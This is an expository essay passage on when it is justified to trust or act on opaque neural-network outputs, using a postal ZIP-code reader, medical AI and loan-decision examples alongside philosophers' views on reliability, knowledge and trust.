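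Suppose the last digit on an envelope is smudged and the network reads it as a 7. In an audit of 10,000 digits, the network misread 50. The audit included 200 smudged digits, and the network misread 20 of them. It read 30 of the smudged digits as 7s and was right about 24. It misread two other smudged 7s.

| Cases counted | Read correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All digits in the audit | 9,950 of 10,000 | 99.5% |
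| Smudged digits | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| Smudged digits that were 7s or that the network read as 7s | 24 of 32 | 75% |

The proposal favours the last row. The postmaster is therefore justified in believing most of the machine's readings but probably not this one, although the same network produced them all. A 75 percent chance of being right is well below the 95 percent needed when a misdirected letter costs a dollar, so a clerk should read this digit.

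A narrow range gives a more relevant figure but a less precise one. With only 32 cases, the true share could be from about 57 to 88 percent. Someone also has to decide which images are similar. Vandenburgh points out that comparing pixels can give the wrong answer, because an X-ray of a patient who stood a few centimetres to one side may differ greatly pixel by pixel although nothing important has changed. To choose a good range, a user needs some idea of what affects the network's accuracy, such as smudges. So judging reliability well takes a little understanding, though much less than a full explanation.

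IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, shows that a system's success in one country may not carry over to another. Durán reports that it was successful in the US market, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best judgement. Doctors in different countries may reasonably treat the same cancer differently, so the disagreement doesn't prove that the program was wrong, but it does mean that a Danish hospital could not rely on the program's US record.

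### Right for the wrong reason

Even within a suitable range, a network may get the right answer by luck. Suppose a woman looks at a stopped clock at 8:14, and it happens to show 8:14. Her belief is true, and looking at clocks is usually a reliable way to tell the time, but she doesn't know what time it is. Vandenburgh argues that users of a network that relies on the wrong features are in a similar situation, because its correct outputs depend partly on luck. On this view, users should trust the network only if they are in a position to know that its outputs are correct.

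Vandenburgh uses a condition called safety to distinguish knowledge from a lucky guess. A belief is safe if it would also be true in similar situations where the person would still hold it. The woman's belief is unsafe because a minute later she would still think it was 8:14.

The same thing could happen with mail. Suppose a company sends its customers reply envelopes with a ZIP code that always ends in 7 and a line printed under that last digit. The network has learned to recognise the line instead of the digit, and it gets nearly every such envelope right. Occasionally a customer reuses an envelope, crosses out the code and writes one that ends in 4 above the same line. The network still answers 7. Its readings of these envelopes are unsafe despite its excellent record.

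A reliabilist can reply that few customers reuse envelopes, so the error rate already reflects this. Vandenburgh answers with a well-known legal example. A bus has caused a crash, and one company runs 80 percent of the buses in the city. The company is probably responsible, but that statistic isn't enough for a court to hold it liable, because it isn't specific to this crash. Some models provide the same kind of evidence. If 2 percent of patients have a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 98 percent of the time.

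Requiring knowledge seems too strict for sorting mail. A post office routinely acts on probabilities, and a sender has little to complain about if the machine reads nearly every code correctly and a carrier catches some of the errors. The court's case is different because it would punish a particular company for something the company may not have done. How much luck is acceptable seems to depend on what people do with the answer and whom that affects.

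Vandenburgh also shows that an irrelevant feature can influence a calculation without changing the answer. Suppose x and y are each 0 or 1, and a program must output x. It calculates z = x + 0.3xy and outputs 1 if z is greater than 0.5. When both inputs are 1, an accurate explanation would list y as an influence, since it raises z from 1 to 1.3. But y never changes the answer, because z is 0 whenever x is 0 and at least 1 whenever x is 1. So if a heatmap highlights the printed line on the reply envelopes, an engineer should cover the line and rerun the image before concluding that the network is at fault.

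### When a person deserves reasons

Durán and Jongsma accept that an algorithm's reliability may justify a doctor in believing its result but not in acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that detects an increased risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the prediction and want to put safety first, but they can't work out which risk to take from the algorithm's record, however accurate the algorithm is.

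Acting on an accurate prediction can make it false. Durán discusses a model, studied by Caruana and colleagues (2015), that predicted the risk to patients with pneumonia. It rated people with asthma as low-risk, which was statistically correct. But doctors expected the prediction to assume that all patients received the same care, and patients with asthma may have done well because hospitals treated them differently. If so, a hospital that sent them home as low-risk would take away the care that had kept their risk low. Doctors could not have foreseen this from the model's record, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would at least have asked why.

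Reliability may also fall short of what the affected person can reasonably expect. Vandenburgh, citing Smart and colleagues (2020) among others, says that an algorithm making decisions about important parts of people's lives, such as medical care, should use the features relevant to each case, and that the process should be transparent and accountable. It may therefore be wrong to impose an algorithm's output on someone even when its reliability makes the output reasonable to believe.

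Durán and Jongsma reply that people can often meet such demands without opening the black box. If a program ranks treatments by how long patients survive, its ranking may not suit a patient who cares more about avoiding suffering. They argue for offering several treatments, describing the risks and letting the patient choose. A fully transparent program that offered only one treatment would have the same problem, so opacity isn't the cause.

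This reply works better for a diagnosis than for a loan, because a rejected applicant has no options to discuss. Durán and Pozzi describe a program that classified a 23-year-old man as having a low income although he had $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1 percent of people with gains above $10,000 had reported low incomes. A report on the classification showed that his marital status, relationship and education influenced it most, rather than his country of origin, which one might have suspected.

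Durán and Pozzi present such reports as a way to justify belief in the output. But the report doesn't show that the man's income is low. The report would be more clearly useful if a bank had used the classification to refuse him a loan, because he could then correct a mistake about his education, or object that his marital status should not count against him even if it helps to predict income.

A rejected borrower has much more use for an explanation than the sender of a misdirected letter. If the machine read a 4 as a 9, the sender can point to the envelope, and the post office can correct the mistake without discussing the network's weights. The borrower has no such evidence, and may be able to challenge only the reasons for the decision.

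Some philosophers answer that this holds machines to a higher standard than people. Durán and Jongsma note that we generally accept the explanations people give after the fact, and they cite work by Zerilli and colleagues, who deny that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. But a loan applicant can hold an officer to the stated reason, even though it may not be the real one, for instance by finding someone in the same position who got a loan.

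Durán and Jongsma also compare medical AI to an MRI scanner, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding it. The comparison is weaker than it seems, because when a scanner behaves strangely, a doctor can call an engineer who understands it, but there may be no such person for a neural network.

### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

Like Jacovi and Miller, many philosophers would say that the postmaster only relies on the machine. On the account Durán and Pozzi survey, trust is reliance plus an "extra factor", such as goodwill, commitment or responsibility. A driver relies on a car to start and is disappointed when it doesn't, but would be confused to feel betrayed by it, because a car can't break a commitment the way a friend who reveals a secret does. Ryan (2020) concludes that people should speak of "reliable AI" instead of "trustworthy AI". Bryson (2018) worries that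 if people treat a system as something that can deserve trust, its makers may blame the system for harm they are responsible for.

Others defend trusting AI but understand trust differently. Ferrario and colleagues say that a person has a simple form of trust in a system if they rely on it without monitoring it. Nickel (2022) holds that a doctor can give an AI system authority over certain questions and expect it to work as it should, while the people who built it are morally obliged to make it work. Sutrop (2019) goes further and says that the only real trust involved is in people and institutions.

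For a mail sorter, most of this dispute is about words, because the same evidence would justify the postmaster in either trusting the network or only relying on it. But the definition can affect what the postmaster does, since someone who thinks of trust as reliance without monitoring may see audits as a sign of distrust and drop them once the network has done well for a while.

It also matters who is responsible for a mistake. A sender whose letter goes astray has no complaint against the network, but may have one against the post office, which decided how much of the network's work to check. The post office in turn relies on its supplier to deliver the network it tested and to announce any changes. If the supplier installs a cheaper network without saying so, the postmaster can reasonably feel betrayed by the supplier.
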